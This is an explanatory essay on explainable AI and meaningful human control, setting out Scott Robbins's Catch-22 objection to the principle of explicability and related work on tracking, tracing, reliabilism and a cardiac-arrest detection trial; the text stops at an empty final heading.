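# Explainable AI, meaningful human control and the Catch-22 objection

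## Opaque models, explanations and meaningful human control

Explainable AI is the field of research into ways of giving people the reasons for an AI system's output. In the usual example, a bank puts a loan application through a model fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model returns a refusal, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer can find out what in the application led to it. Many ethical guidelines therefore require such systems to come with explanations, in the hope of keeping a person in control of the decision. A loan officer who learns that a refusal was based on the applicant's neighbourhood, for example, could overturn it. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) objects that this requirement defeats itself. To judge the explanation, the officer must already know which considerations (facts for or against a decision, such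 as an applicant's debts) are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan. But if the bank knows this, its programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program, and it no longer needs the opaque model. Robbins calls this a catch-22, after Joseph Heller's novel about bomber crews, in which only an insane man may stop flying missions, but asking to stop proves that he is sane.

### How a program and a trained network arrive at an output

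Programmers can automate the loan decision by writing the rules themselves. Suppose the bank's lending staff decide to refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income or who have missed a payment in the past year. The program checks each application against these two rules and returns the answer. This is hand-coded AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI). To explain a refusal, someone at the bank looks up which rule applied. If the applicant still gets no reason, the bank is keeping it secret. The weakness of this approach is that programmers can only write rules for situations they have thought of, so an unforeseen case may get an absurd answer.

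Machine learning means building a model by fitting it to examples instead of writing rules for it by hand, such as the rule that debt counts against an applicant. For the loan model, the examples are old applications, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid. Robbins mainly has neural networks in mind, which consist of layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds in an old application, compares the network's output with whether the borrower repaid, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many rounds, the outputs fit the records well, and the bank can use the network on new applicants.

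The bank can print out all of these weights, and anyone could then recalculate the refusal by hand, step by step, but they would still not know the reason for it. Part of the difficulty is the number of weights. Even a small network with twenty inputs and two layers of a hundred units has about 12,000. The larger difficulty is that no single weight represents a consideration. Every unit in the first layer combines the applicant's debt with income, savings, postcode and the other inputs, and the debt's effect there depends on those other figures.

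Suppose a unit multiplies debt by 2 and savings by −3, both in thousands of euros. For an applicant with debts of 10 and savings of 8, the sum is 20 − 24 = −4, so the unit passes on zero, as it would if the debts rose to 11. For an applicant with the same debts but savings of only 2, the sum is 20 − 6 = 14, and every further thousand of debt adds 2. The same weight on debt therefore affects the result for the second applicant but not for the first, and the next layer combines a hundred such results. A loan officer needs an explanation in terms of debts and savings, which 12,000 weights do not provide. Such a model is opaque because people can inspect its calculations but cannot learn from them why it gave a particular output. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that the designers have much the same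 difficulty.

Robbins illustrates the gap with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. Its developers published how it chooses a move. The program simulates many continuations of the game, counts how often the simulations pass through each possible move, and plays the move with the highest count. For a reader with the training to follow it, this explains how the program chose the move, but it doesn't identify the features of the move that were reasons to play it.

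### What counts as an explanation

A bank that wants reasons can use a readable model from the start, meaning one whose structure a person can follow. Researchers often call such models interpretable. The hand-coded program with its two rules is readable, but a learned model can be too. A training program can search the bank's records for the yes-or-no questions that best separate borrowers who repaid from borrowers who did not, and stop after three or four. The result is a short decision tree, and the loan officer can trace an application through it. Whether a model is readable is therefore a separate question from whether people wrote it or fitted it to data. This matters for the Catch-22 objection because Robbins mostly leaves readable learned models aside and treats machine learning as opaque.

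The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Many of these methods change the input and record how the output changes. For the refused applicant, the method might raise the income a little, then lower the debts, running the network again after each change. After enough runs, it can show that debt affected the output most, or that the same application with 3,000 euros less debt would have passed. For a brain scan, the result might be a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a tumour diagnosis. The loan officer or physician receives an inference from the model's behaviour, and that inference can be mistaken. In 2019, Robbins thought that even the more successful methods yielded only "educated guesses". A short decision tree requires no such inference because the reader can see the model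 itself.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. An explanation of one output gives the reasons for this refusal. An explanation of a whole model describes how it treats applicants in general, for instance that debt weighs more heavily than length of employment. A general explanation can be accurate and still not explain this refusal, if the applicant is one of the few who were refused for a different reason. Robbins reads the guidelines as calling for explanations of single outputs. His example is from 2015, when Google's image software labelled two young black people as gorillas. He doubts that anyone would have been satisfied to hear that features of the picture correlated highly with training images of gorillas. That is true of every picture the software labels as gorillas, and people wanted to know what it was about this picture that produced the label.

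A developer can publish where the training records came from, how accurate the model is and how it was checked for bias, yet be unable to explain a single refusal. Following a 2017 classification by Edwards and Veale, Robbins calls this sort of information "model-centric explanations", though most of it is documentation and doesn't explain anything the model does. He grants that it may help a society decide whether to use a model at all. It can also reveal faults that an explanation would miss. For example, one program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless performs poorly on dark skin. Comparing its error rates for different groups of patients would reveal this problem, but a correct list of the considerations it uses would not, because according to Robbins skin colour is not among them.

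### The principle of explicability

By 2019 companies, campaign groups and academics had published ethical principles that called for explanations, under names such as transparency, explainability and understandability. Luciano Floridi and colleagues used the word "explicability" in *AI4People* (2018), a set of recommendations for what they called a good AI society. In the passage that Robbins quotes, they ask for a framework to "enhance the explicability of AI systems that make socially significant decisions". They want individuals to have access to "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially when the consequences are unwelcome. They argue that delegating a decision to a machine is itself a choice about who should decide, and that this choice promotes human autonomy only if people make it with "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us".

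Other proposals differed in how much explanation they demanded. The Public Voice, a coalition set up by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that all individuals have "the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns ...", including the factors, logic and techniques behind the outcome. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, made a narrower request in 2017. It wanted a competent human authority to be able to audit the explanation whenever an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, and people to be able to find out why a system had caused harm. Google promised "relevant explanations" but did not specify who decides what is relevant. In the European Union, many read a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Other legal scholars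 deny that the text creates such a right.

Robbins does not dispute that explanations are often useful. A meteorologist may want to know what a forecasting model has picked up on, but she does nothing wrong if she uses an accurate forecast without knowing. The principle of explicability, however, is a moral requirement. Its supporters hold that in certain settings it is wrong to act on an output that nobody can explain. Robbins considers several grounds for it. One is that an explanation helps investigators after an accident, as when a self-driving car swerves into a barrier. He finds this too narrow, because an applicant whom a bank has wrongly refused may never learn that anything went wrong, and so would not ask for an explanation. He thinks the main purpose is to make sure that a decision does not rest on unethical considerations such as race, or irrelevant ones such as an applicant's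 star sign, and to let a person step in if it does. He calls this "meaningful human control".

### From weapons to loans

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. According to Nathan Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined it when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. From 2013, Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each attack. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that is only formal. A soldier who presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target is formally in control of the weapon, but Roff and Moyes argued in 2016 that this is not human control in any substantive sense if the soldier acts "without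 cognitive clarity or awareness".

Many states that did not want a ban on autonomous weapons quickly welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control". Abbink and colleagues attribute this to three advantages: a requirement of control, unlike a ban, leaves room for some autonomous functions; diplomats and the public can understand it without technical training; and it let delegations avoid the old dispute over how to define autonomy. But the vagueness that made the phrase so acceptable also left its meaning unsettled. Wood notes that Article 36 gave little more than a passing idea of what such control involves, and philosophers have since proposed rival accounts of it.

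In the UN negotiations, "context-appropriate human judgment and control" has replaced "meaningful human control". Wood attributes the change to a feeling among some states that the older wording had become too political. The government experts' final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but delegations cut references to explainability, predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November, member states agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

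The original phrase is still widely used outside the weapons talks. Researchers now apply it to driverless vehicles, surgical and care robots, and software that supports decisions in recruitment or medical diagnosis. According to Abbink and colleagues, it spread because in each of these cases a system carries out tasks that affect people's interests, and someone has to decide what part humans should keep. The phrase fits some cases better than others. The driver of a partly automated car may have no time to react when the automation fails, so requiring her to approve each manoeuvre would achieve little.

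People who decide on loans, sentences and medical care usually have more time, but they can be in much the same position as the soldier at the fire button. A loan officer may pass along every refusal the model returns, a judge may sentence a convict according to the label "high risk" in the file, and a physician may copy a program's diagnosis into the record. All of them have the authority to say no, but without an explanation they have little basis for deciding when to do so. Robbins argues that people who demand explanations are relying on a notion of control that fits this situation: the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output. He does not claim that this is the best account of meaningful human control. He gives the example of a police officer who tells a court that an offender is high-risk. The judge may accept the label if the officer's reason is that the offender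 threatened further violence while in custody, but should reject it if the reason is that she is dark-skinned and looks menacing. Robbins takes supporters of the principle of explicability to want the judge to be able to evaluate the reasons in the same way when the label comes from an algorithm.

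## How an explanation is supposed to give a person control

Robbins does not number the steps by which an explanation is supposed to give a judge or a loan officer control over an algorithm's output, but they run roughly as follows:

1. The system supplies the considerations that contributed to its output. A loan model, for instance, returns a refusal together with the information that the applicant's debts are high relative to her income.
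2. A person who knows the field compares these considerations with its norms and best practices. A loan officer can tell whether that level of debt is a good ground for refusing a loan.
3. The person now has a basis on which to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output.
4. Because she had the information and the power to stop a bad decision, she is morally responsible for the decision that results. It is therefore under meaningful human control.

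Robbins does not define the four powers in step 3 separately, but each has a natural meaning in a bank. The loan officer accepts a refusal by sending it out. She disregards it by putting it aside and assessing the application herself. She challenges it by asking for a review, perhaps because the debt figure looks wrong, and she overrules it by granting the loan. Robbins thinks an explanation gives her the information she needs to use these powers well, which she would not get if her employer simply declared her responsible for whatever the model does. He finds a similar demand in the debate on weapons, where the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asked that operators have enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful.

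Step 1 assumes that there is a method for finding the considerations the model really used. Step 2 assumes that the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable, which is where the Catch-22 objection starts. Step 3 assumes that she has enough time and authority to act. Step 4 is a claim about moral responsibility, and other accounts of meaningful human control establish responsibility in a different way.

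### Who needs the explanation, and for what

People want explanations for many purposes, but Robbins grounds the principle of explicability only in the prevention of harm. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov might play better if he learned why a program chose a certain move, but leaving the move unexplained harms nobody, whereas an unexplained loan refusal may conceal a decision based on race. An explanation can prevent such harm without being interesting. If a loan officer reads that an applicant was refused because her debts are too high for her income, the officer knows enough about the refusal, even without learning anything new about lending.

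The explanation is also meant for the user of the system, not the person the decision is about. A heat map of a brain scan is probably useless to the patient, but the physician is responsible for the diagnosis and has the training to evaluate the map. A refused loan applicant might be interested to hear that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her, but she still would not know whether it was high enough to justify the refusal. Applicants may have their own claim to an explanation, for example so they can contest the decision, but Robbins treats meeting such claims as a separate ethical goal because it would not give anyone at the bank control over the model.

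Finally, the explanation must give the user the reasons for the output. A description of how the system produced the output may not include them. Robbins compares two answers from a child who has hit her brother. She could say that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high speed, or that he had taken her favourite stuffed animal. Only the second answer gives her parents a reason to evaluate. The published description of how AlphaGo chooses its moves is like the first answer, while the police officer's report that the offender made threats in custody is like the second.

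Robbins argues that AlphaGo's record is not reason enough to trust its move. An excellent record makes a mistake less likely, but it does not help anyone recognise the mistake when it occurs. Robbins gives the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asks why, saying that the best heart surgeon in the world made the decision does not answer the question.

On this view, the nurse or the judge needs all the considerations that contributed to the decision, and only those. Models with many inputs may be unable to meet this standard. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that when a system draws on hundreds or thousands of variables, each may contribute only slightly. A complete list would then overwhelm the reader, and a short list would make a few variables seem more important than they were.

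### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A true explanation of a decision can fail to justify it. Robbins imagines a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking more balanced. This explains the move but does not justify it, since the look of the board doesn't affect who wins. The move may still happen to be the best one available, but then other facts justify it, such as a threat the player never thought of. Even then, it would be unwise to take the player's advice on the next move.

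The same can happen in court. An algorithm may label an offender dangerous because of her race, and she may in fact be dangerous. The label is then correct, but her race does not support it. Kozlovski gives a similar example from recruitment. A system recommends against an applicant because of her skin colour, and the company later discovers that she had forged her diploma. If the company checked only whether it had been right to reject her, it would find no fault with the system. The user in step 2 therefore has to examine the considerations behind the output as well as the output itself. A correct decision made on a bad ground does not guarantee a correct decision for the next applicant, and it may still wrong the person it concerns.

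### Tracking and tracing

So far, control has meant that a person examines each output before acting on it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose an account that does not require this. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that she should help but be unable to go outside, so the process behind her behaviour does not respond well enough to reasons. When a person has been brainwashed, the process may respond to reasons but is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and they derive two conditions for meaningful human control,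 called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new photographs. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier had learned to respond to the snow. To track the animals themselves, it would have to meet two conditions against a wide variety of backgrounds:

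- If a photograph showed a wolf, the classifier would label it a wolf.
- If a photograph showed a husky, the classifier would not label it a wolf.

The classifier fails the second condition because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. It has made no mistakes so far, but the conditions also cover photographs that nobody has shown it. Similarly, a loan model that tracked the ability to repay would accept applicants who could afford the loan and refuse those who could not, whatever neighbourhood they lived in.

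A developer can test for tracking without an explanation of each output, for example by giving the classifier a photograph of a husky in the snow and seeing which label it returns. Many post-hoc explanations also come from changing the input and recording the result, so the evidence may be much the same. But the developer uses it before anyone relies on the system, while the loan officer in Robbins's steps judges each refusal as it arrives. However, the developer must suspect that the snow affects the label before she can test for it, and explanations of a few outputs might give her that idea. Explanations can therefore help people achieve tracking, although the tracking condition does not require them.

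Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely when she hits someone, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink when she knew she would be driving.

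Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system. He can override it, for instance when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding hers, but he has no time to study the reasons for a manoeuvre. His main duty is to check before the flight, or have an inspector check, that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the neglect. If he fulfilled this duty, responsibility may trace to the designers or the people who maintained the aircraft.

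Tracing can fail even when each relevant fact is known to someone. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that military commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, lacking training, overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that it is outside meaningful human control. Better training for the commanders could solve this problem, so an explanation of each target would not be the only remedy.

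The amount of explanation that tracing requires depends on what it means to understand a system's capabilities. Kozlovski notes that the account deliberately leaves open whether someone must know the system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves. Knowing how it typically behaves seems to be enough for the pilot. When software recommends a decision to a person, such as a judge or a recruiter, Kozlovski thinks that giving that person access to the system's reasons will often be an effective way to achieve tracing, but warns against reducing tracing to a problem of explainability.

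### Which reasons a system should follow

A system can satisfy both conditions and still serve a bad end. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to the commander's wrongful reasons, and the attack traces back to a person who understood what she was doing. By the same logic, a bank would be in control of a model that carried out its directors' wish to refuse black applicants. This control would make the directors blameworthy, but it would not protect the applicants from discrimination. Robbins, by contrast, thinks the main purpose of control is to keep unacceptable considerations out of the decision.

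Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, attributes the trouble to an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Similarly, the balanced look of the board motivates the move made by Robbins's chess player but does not count in its favour. Veluwenkamp observes that several researchers who put the tracking condition into practice interpreted it in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

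He argues that this cannot be right because of where the tracking condition comes from. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's explain why someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control over taking a drug. She acts on a motivating reason, because she wants the drug and believes it will bring her pleasure, but she cannot respond to the normative reasons to stop, such as the better life she would have. If tracking owes its plausibility to these theories, then a system under meaningful human control must respond to normative reasons too. The directors' model would fail this test, because an applicant's race is no reason to refuse her a loan.

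Kozlovski objects that a system tracking only normative reasons may interfere too much. A gambling addict might tell a driverless car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. He has good reason not to go, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could answer that a passenger's right to choose his destination is itself a normative reason for the car to obey. This answer seems plausible for cars, but it shows that judging whether a system tracks the right reasons first takes a lot of moral argument.

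Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can identify who is responsible. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for the operator of a system is equally a reason for its designer, so the reasons that the system tracks belong to neither of them in particular. He therefore prefers to settle responsibility by tracing alone. None of this requires an explanation of each output. But he adds that a person who has to approve or reject a system's recommendations needs enough information to assess whether they are correct. Otherwise she cannot judge when to intervene, and it would be inappropriate to hold her responsible for her choice. Reasons for the recommendation might help her, and so might independent evidence about the case.

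### When good reasons support more than one decision

Even with a complete and accurate list of reasons, a person may not know whether to follow a recommendation. Kozlovski uses the term "reasons underdetermination" for cases where the reasons for two options show neither that one is better nor that they are equally good. For example, a commanding officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages might negotiate with them or punish them, lightly or severely. He has to consider justice, deterrence and reconciliation, which can't be measured in a common unit. A programmer could assign each of them a number and have a computer calculate the best response, but the numbers would be invented, and more information or computing power wouldn't change that.

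The problem affects what an explanation can do in step 3. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A rather than patient B, and gives A's overall health as the reason. The doctor may find nothing wrong with that reason, but other facts favor B. If B's family asks why he was passed over, A's health is only part of an answer. The doctor would also need to know how the system weighed the facts about A against those about B. Kozlovski thinks a simpler explanation may be enough to show that a decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons. It is not enough for a doctor who has to defend a choice between two acceptable options, and who may also hesitate to contest a recommendation when the reasons allow for either. A list of considerations therefore gives the doctor a better basis for overruling a decision that rests on a bad reason than for accepting one that rests on good reasons.

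### Whether control requires an explanation

Brand, a researcher in AI ethics at Télécom Paris, argues that explainable AI is necessary for meaningful human control. In morally important situations, an explanation of a system's output allows people to justify what they do. Being able to justify an action helps to make them responsible for it, and that responsibility brings meaningful human control. This is close to the route that Robbins describes, but the premises support only the claim that an explanation can lead to control. Brand's conclusion would follow only if people had no other way to justify relying on a system. The pilot seems to have another way, since he can point to the checks before the flight and to the rule that he should defer to the system in an emergency, even if he does not know why it made the aircraft climb.

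Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue more cautiously, in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that explanations in terms of reasons are often the most suitable way to ensure that someone is responsible. In their example, a manager called Herbert rejects a job application from a woman called April because an accredited system recommends it. Unknown to him, the system is biased against black women. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues hold that a person is responsible for doing something only if she could know that she is doing it, so Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination. With an accurate account of the reasons for and against April, and of how strongly each counted, he could have known that he was discriminating.

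Supporters of tracking and tracing can look for the remedy earlier, when the system was accredited. Whoever accredited it could have compared its recommendations for black women with those for equally qualified applicants, and responsibility for the discrimination may trace back to their failure to do so. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that, according to these supporters, people can meet both conditions without explainability. Santoni de Sio went further in a 2024 passage that Kozlovski quotes, calling explainability neither sufficient nor necessary for closing gaps in responsibility. An earlier test might have spared April the discrimination, which a finding of responsibility would not do, but it would not give Herbert any way to judge the recommendation in front of him.

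The need for an explanation depends on who is meant to have control, and over what. In a 2023 analysis of the phrase "meaningful human control", Robbins distinguished designers, operators, governments and the people a system judges. A designer can exercise control through the choice of training data, and a government can ban a particular use, without an explanation of any single output. Control without an explanation is harder for an operator who reviews individual cases. Robbins gives the example of the architect Eyal Weizman, who lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The analyst on the case told Weizman that he did not know what had prompted the flag and would need fifteen years of detailed travel history to find out whether Weizman was a threat. The analyst could perhaps have checked the output without an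 explanation, but only if Weizman gave up his own privacy and other people's.

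## Which decisions require an explanation

Weizman could reasonably expect someone to tell him why he had lost his permission to travel. Ke Jie, the Go champion whom AlphaGo defeated in 2017, received no explanation for any of the program's moves, and hardly anyone would say that DeepMind owed him one. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on what is being decided, whoever or whatever decides it, so a principle requiring AI systems to explain themselves simply because they are AI is misdirected.

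### The decision and the decision-maker

Robbins thinks that, in general, a decision needs an explanation if it can cause harm, in a broad sense that includes violating someone's rights. In his view, anyone who makes such a decision and cannot explain it does wrong. For example, when his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation because she has hurt someone. But if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why, he is content with that. He thinks it would be unreasonable to ask her to justify everything she does, or to require all children to be "explicable".

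A rule requiring every AI system to be explainable would push developers towards hand-coded programs, which are easy to explain but often less powerful, even for tasks where nobody needs an explanation. Many guidelines avoid this by asking for explanations only when a decision significantly affects people. Robbins replies that the guidelines must then specify which decisions those are. The resulting list of decisions that need explaining applies to human officials as much as to software.

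There may still be a reason for a separate rule for AI. People can ask a human official for her reasons afterwards, and she can usually give some, even if they are incomplete. A bank that has installed an opaque model may have none to give when an applicant asks, so it has to consider explanations before it chooses the model, much as a government checks that candidates can write a reasoned judgment before appointing them as judges. That requirement applies to the decision-maker, but it exists because of the decisions she will make, so Robbins could accept it.

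Robbins goes further and concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. A bank could still automate its loan decisions, but only with hand-coded AI. Elsewhere in the same paper he is more cautious and calls the need for an explanation a good reason not to use *opaque* AI. If post-hoc explanations are as unreliable as he believed in 2019, the cautious version follows, but the stronger one does not, because it would also exclude learned models that a loan officer can read, such as a short decision tree.

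### Card locks and moles

Robbins thinks his conclusion would still allow machine learning to be used outside games, for example to detect credit card fraud. A model flags a suspicious payment, and the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made it. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer can correct it without knowing the model's reasons, because she knows whether the payment was hers. Robbins sees no need for an explanation here and thinks all that matters is whether the model performs well compared with other methods.

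A card locked by mistake can do some harm, for instance to a traveller who cannot pay for her hotel. The case is easy because the customer can quickly discover the mistake and undo it. The fraud flag is a verifiable output, which someone can check without knowing how the model reached it. A loan refusal is much harder to check. The model predicts that the applicant would not repay, the bank turns her away, and nobody ever learns whether she would have repaid.

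Robbins also exempts the program that classifies photographs of moles. Doctors make the same judgement by looking at the mole. They have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to explain. Robbins sees no reason to demand more of a program, especially one that outperforms dermatologists. He adds that if the program labels a mole malignant, the only consequence is a biopsy.

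However, the biopsy catches only false alarms. If the program wrongly labels a mole harmless, the patient may go home without a biopsy and later die of the cancer. By Robbins's own test, a decision that can do this much harm should need an explanation. His verdict seems to rest instead on the facts that a doctor could not explain the classification much better and that researchers can measure in advance how often the program is right. These are reasons to trust a reliable system even when the risk is high, which goes further than saying that low-risk systems need no explanation.

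### The cardiac arrest detector

Robbins's most ambitious example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. Emergency calls are a high-risk setting, but Robbins argues that the program itself cannot cause harm. At worst it misses a cardiac arrest, which leaves the operator no worse off than she would have been without it. He therefore thinks people should judge it by its accuracy. He gives its accuracy as 93 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and says it is 30 seconds faster on average.

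This argument leaves out two ways an alert system can do harm. Operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one, a worry that Robbins acknowledges in a footnote and credits to the philosopher Seumas Miller. A false alert can also send an ambulance to someone who does not need it.

Researchers in Copenhagen have studied a detector of this kind in detail. It transcribes the caller's speech and classifies the text. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), it gives dispatchers no explanation of its predictions. In an early test on 108,607 calls, the detector recognised 84.1 per cent of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 72.5 per cent, as the trade site HealthManagement reported in *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019). The detector's median time was 44 seconds,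 against 54 for the dispatchers. Its advantage was clear, but smaller than the one Robbins reports.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested whether the alerts helped dispatchers. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the detector processed 169,049 emergency calls. Whenever it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers later used a national registry to identify which patients had had a cardiac arrest. After exclusions, such as calls where someone had already started resuscitation, they compared 654 confirmed cases.

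Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 per cent), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent). The difference was small enough to be due to chance. The alert did not make dispatchers faster either, since both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average. The detector had identified all 654 arrests, because the comparison included only calls that triggered it. Dispatchers still missed 54 of them, including 22 where the alert was on the screen.

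The trial cannot rule out a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests, which left less than ten points to gain. Across all calls, including those where the detector raised no alert, it found 85.0 per cent of arrests and dispatchers found 77.5 per cent, but dispatchers made little use of its greater sensitivity.

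The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, since 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts assigned to their screens were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, displayed or suppressed, they would have recognised the 54 missed arrests but sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. The extra dispatches may be justified, but Robbins's worst case does not include them.

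No group in the trial received explanations, so the result does not show that explanations would have helped. Blomberg and colleagues recommend fewer false alerts and say they should have given dispatchers more training. An explanation might help a dispatcher pick out the true alerts, but she has very little time to read it, and she can ask the caller whether the patient is breathing. Robbins may therefore be right that the detector should not have to provide explanations. But its accuracy was a poor guide to its benefit, which depended on what dispatchers did with the alerts.

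### Reliability in place of an explanation

Several philosophers go further than Robbins, arguing that even high-risk decisions can rest on an opaque system if it is reliable enough. Alex London made this case for medicine in 2019. As Buijsman (2023) recounts in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments harmed patients because the plausible theories behind them were false. London concludes that careful testing is a better basis for medical decisions than an explanation. If hospitals prefer a less accurate program because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed.

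Buijsman objects that a doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribes it, by pointing to the patient's symptoms and to trials in which lithium helped similar patients. A diagnostic program takes over part of this reasoning, so its opacity affects the decision itself, whereas the opacity of lithium concerns only the treatment. London could answer that a doctor who relies on a well-tested program has a comparable reason, because the program has been right about similar patients. She would then have a reason to believe the diagnosis, but she still wouldn't know which of the patient's symptoms or test results support it. She may need to know that if her own examination points to a different disease.

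Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the argument into a theory of when people may believe an opaque system. They call it computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Suppose a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff may trust the dose because the program is reliable, and they can establish its reliability through four kinds of evidence:

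- Developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check that the results do not depend on some simplification in the model.
- They look at the record of similar systems, including the failures.
- Experts in the field assess the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that an explanation could do the same job. A doctor who sees a convincing heat map still needs some reason to believe that it represents the model correctly. If the tool that drew the map is opaque, she seems to need another tool to check it, and so on. Buijsman replies that some methods do describe part of a model's behaviour correctly. Suppose the explanation is that an applicant would have received the loan with 3,000 euros less debt. The bank can check this by running the model on the same application with the debt reduced by that amount. This leaves most of the model unexplained,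 but it does not require an endless series of tools.

The fourth kind of evidence, expert assessment, may itself require an explanation. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a program that assigns people a criminality score from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would be unreliable on Durán and Jongsma's account, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. But an expert can only raise this objection if she knows that the program relies on faces. Here she does, because a photograph is its only input. If the program had hundreds of inputs, she might need an explanation to find out which ones mattered.

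Durán and Jongsma also limit their claim to belief. A reliable program may justify a doctor in believing a prediction without settling what she should do about it. They describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. If it reports a raised risk, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction, and both are trying to keep the baby safe. The doctor has to be able to discuss these options with the patient or family, even if she cannot explain the program. On this account, reliability can replace an explanation of the prediction, but someone still has to explain the decision. This fits Robbins's view that the need for explanation lies in the decision, but not his advice to keep machine learning out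 of such decisions.

According to Buijsman, Maya Krishnan (2020) considers three reasons for wanting to understand a model. The first is to justify relying on it, but she argues, like Durán and Jongsma, that its reliability is enough justification. The second is to detect discrimination, which she thinks people can do by comparing the model's outcomes for different groups. The third is to help a doctor who disagrees with the model decide between its diagnosis and her own. Krishnan suggests that the doctor only needs to know which features the model used. This is the weakest of the three answers, because if the doctor and the model used the same symptoms and reached different diagnoses, knowing the features gives her no reason to prefer either.

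Buijsman finds the same idea of justice behind these arguments. John Rawls described a criminal trial as a case of imperfect procedural justice: courts sometimes convict innocent people, but the procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, and a particular verdict is justified because the court followed the procedure. Similarly, a decision based on an opaque model would be justified if the model is usually right. Buijsman's first objection accepts this standard but applies it to the final decision, which a better model does not necessarily improve. People may follow a model when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, as the Copenhagen dispatchers did.

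### What the person judged can claim

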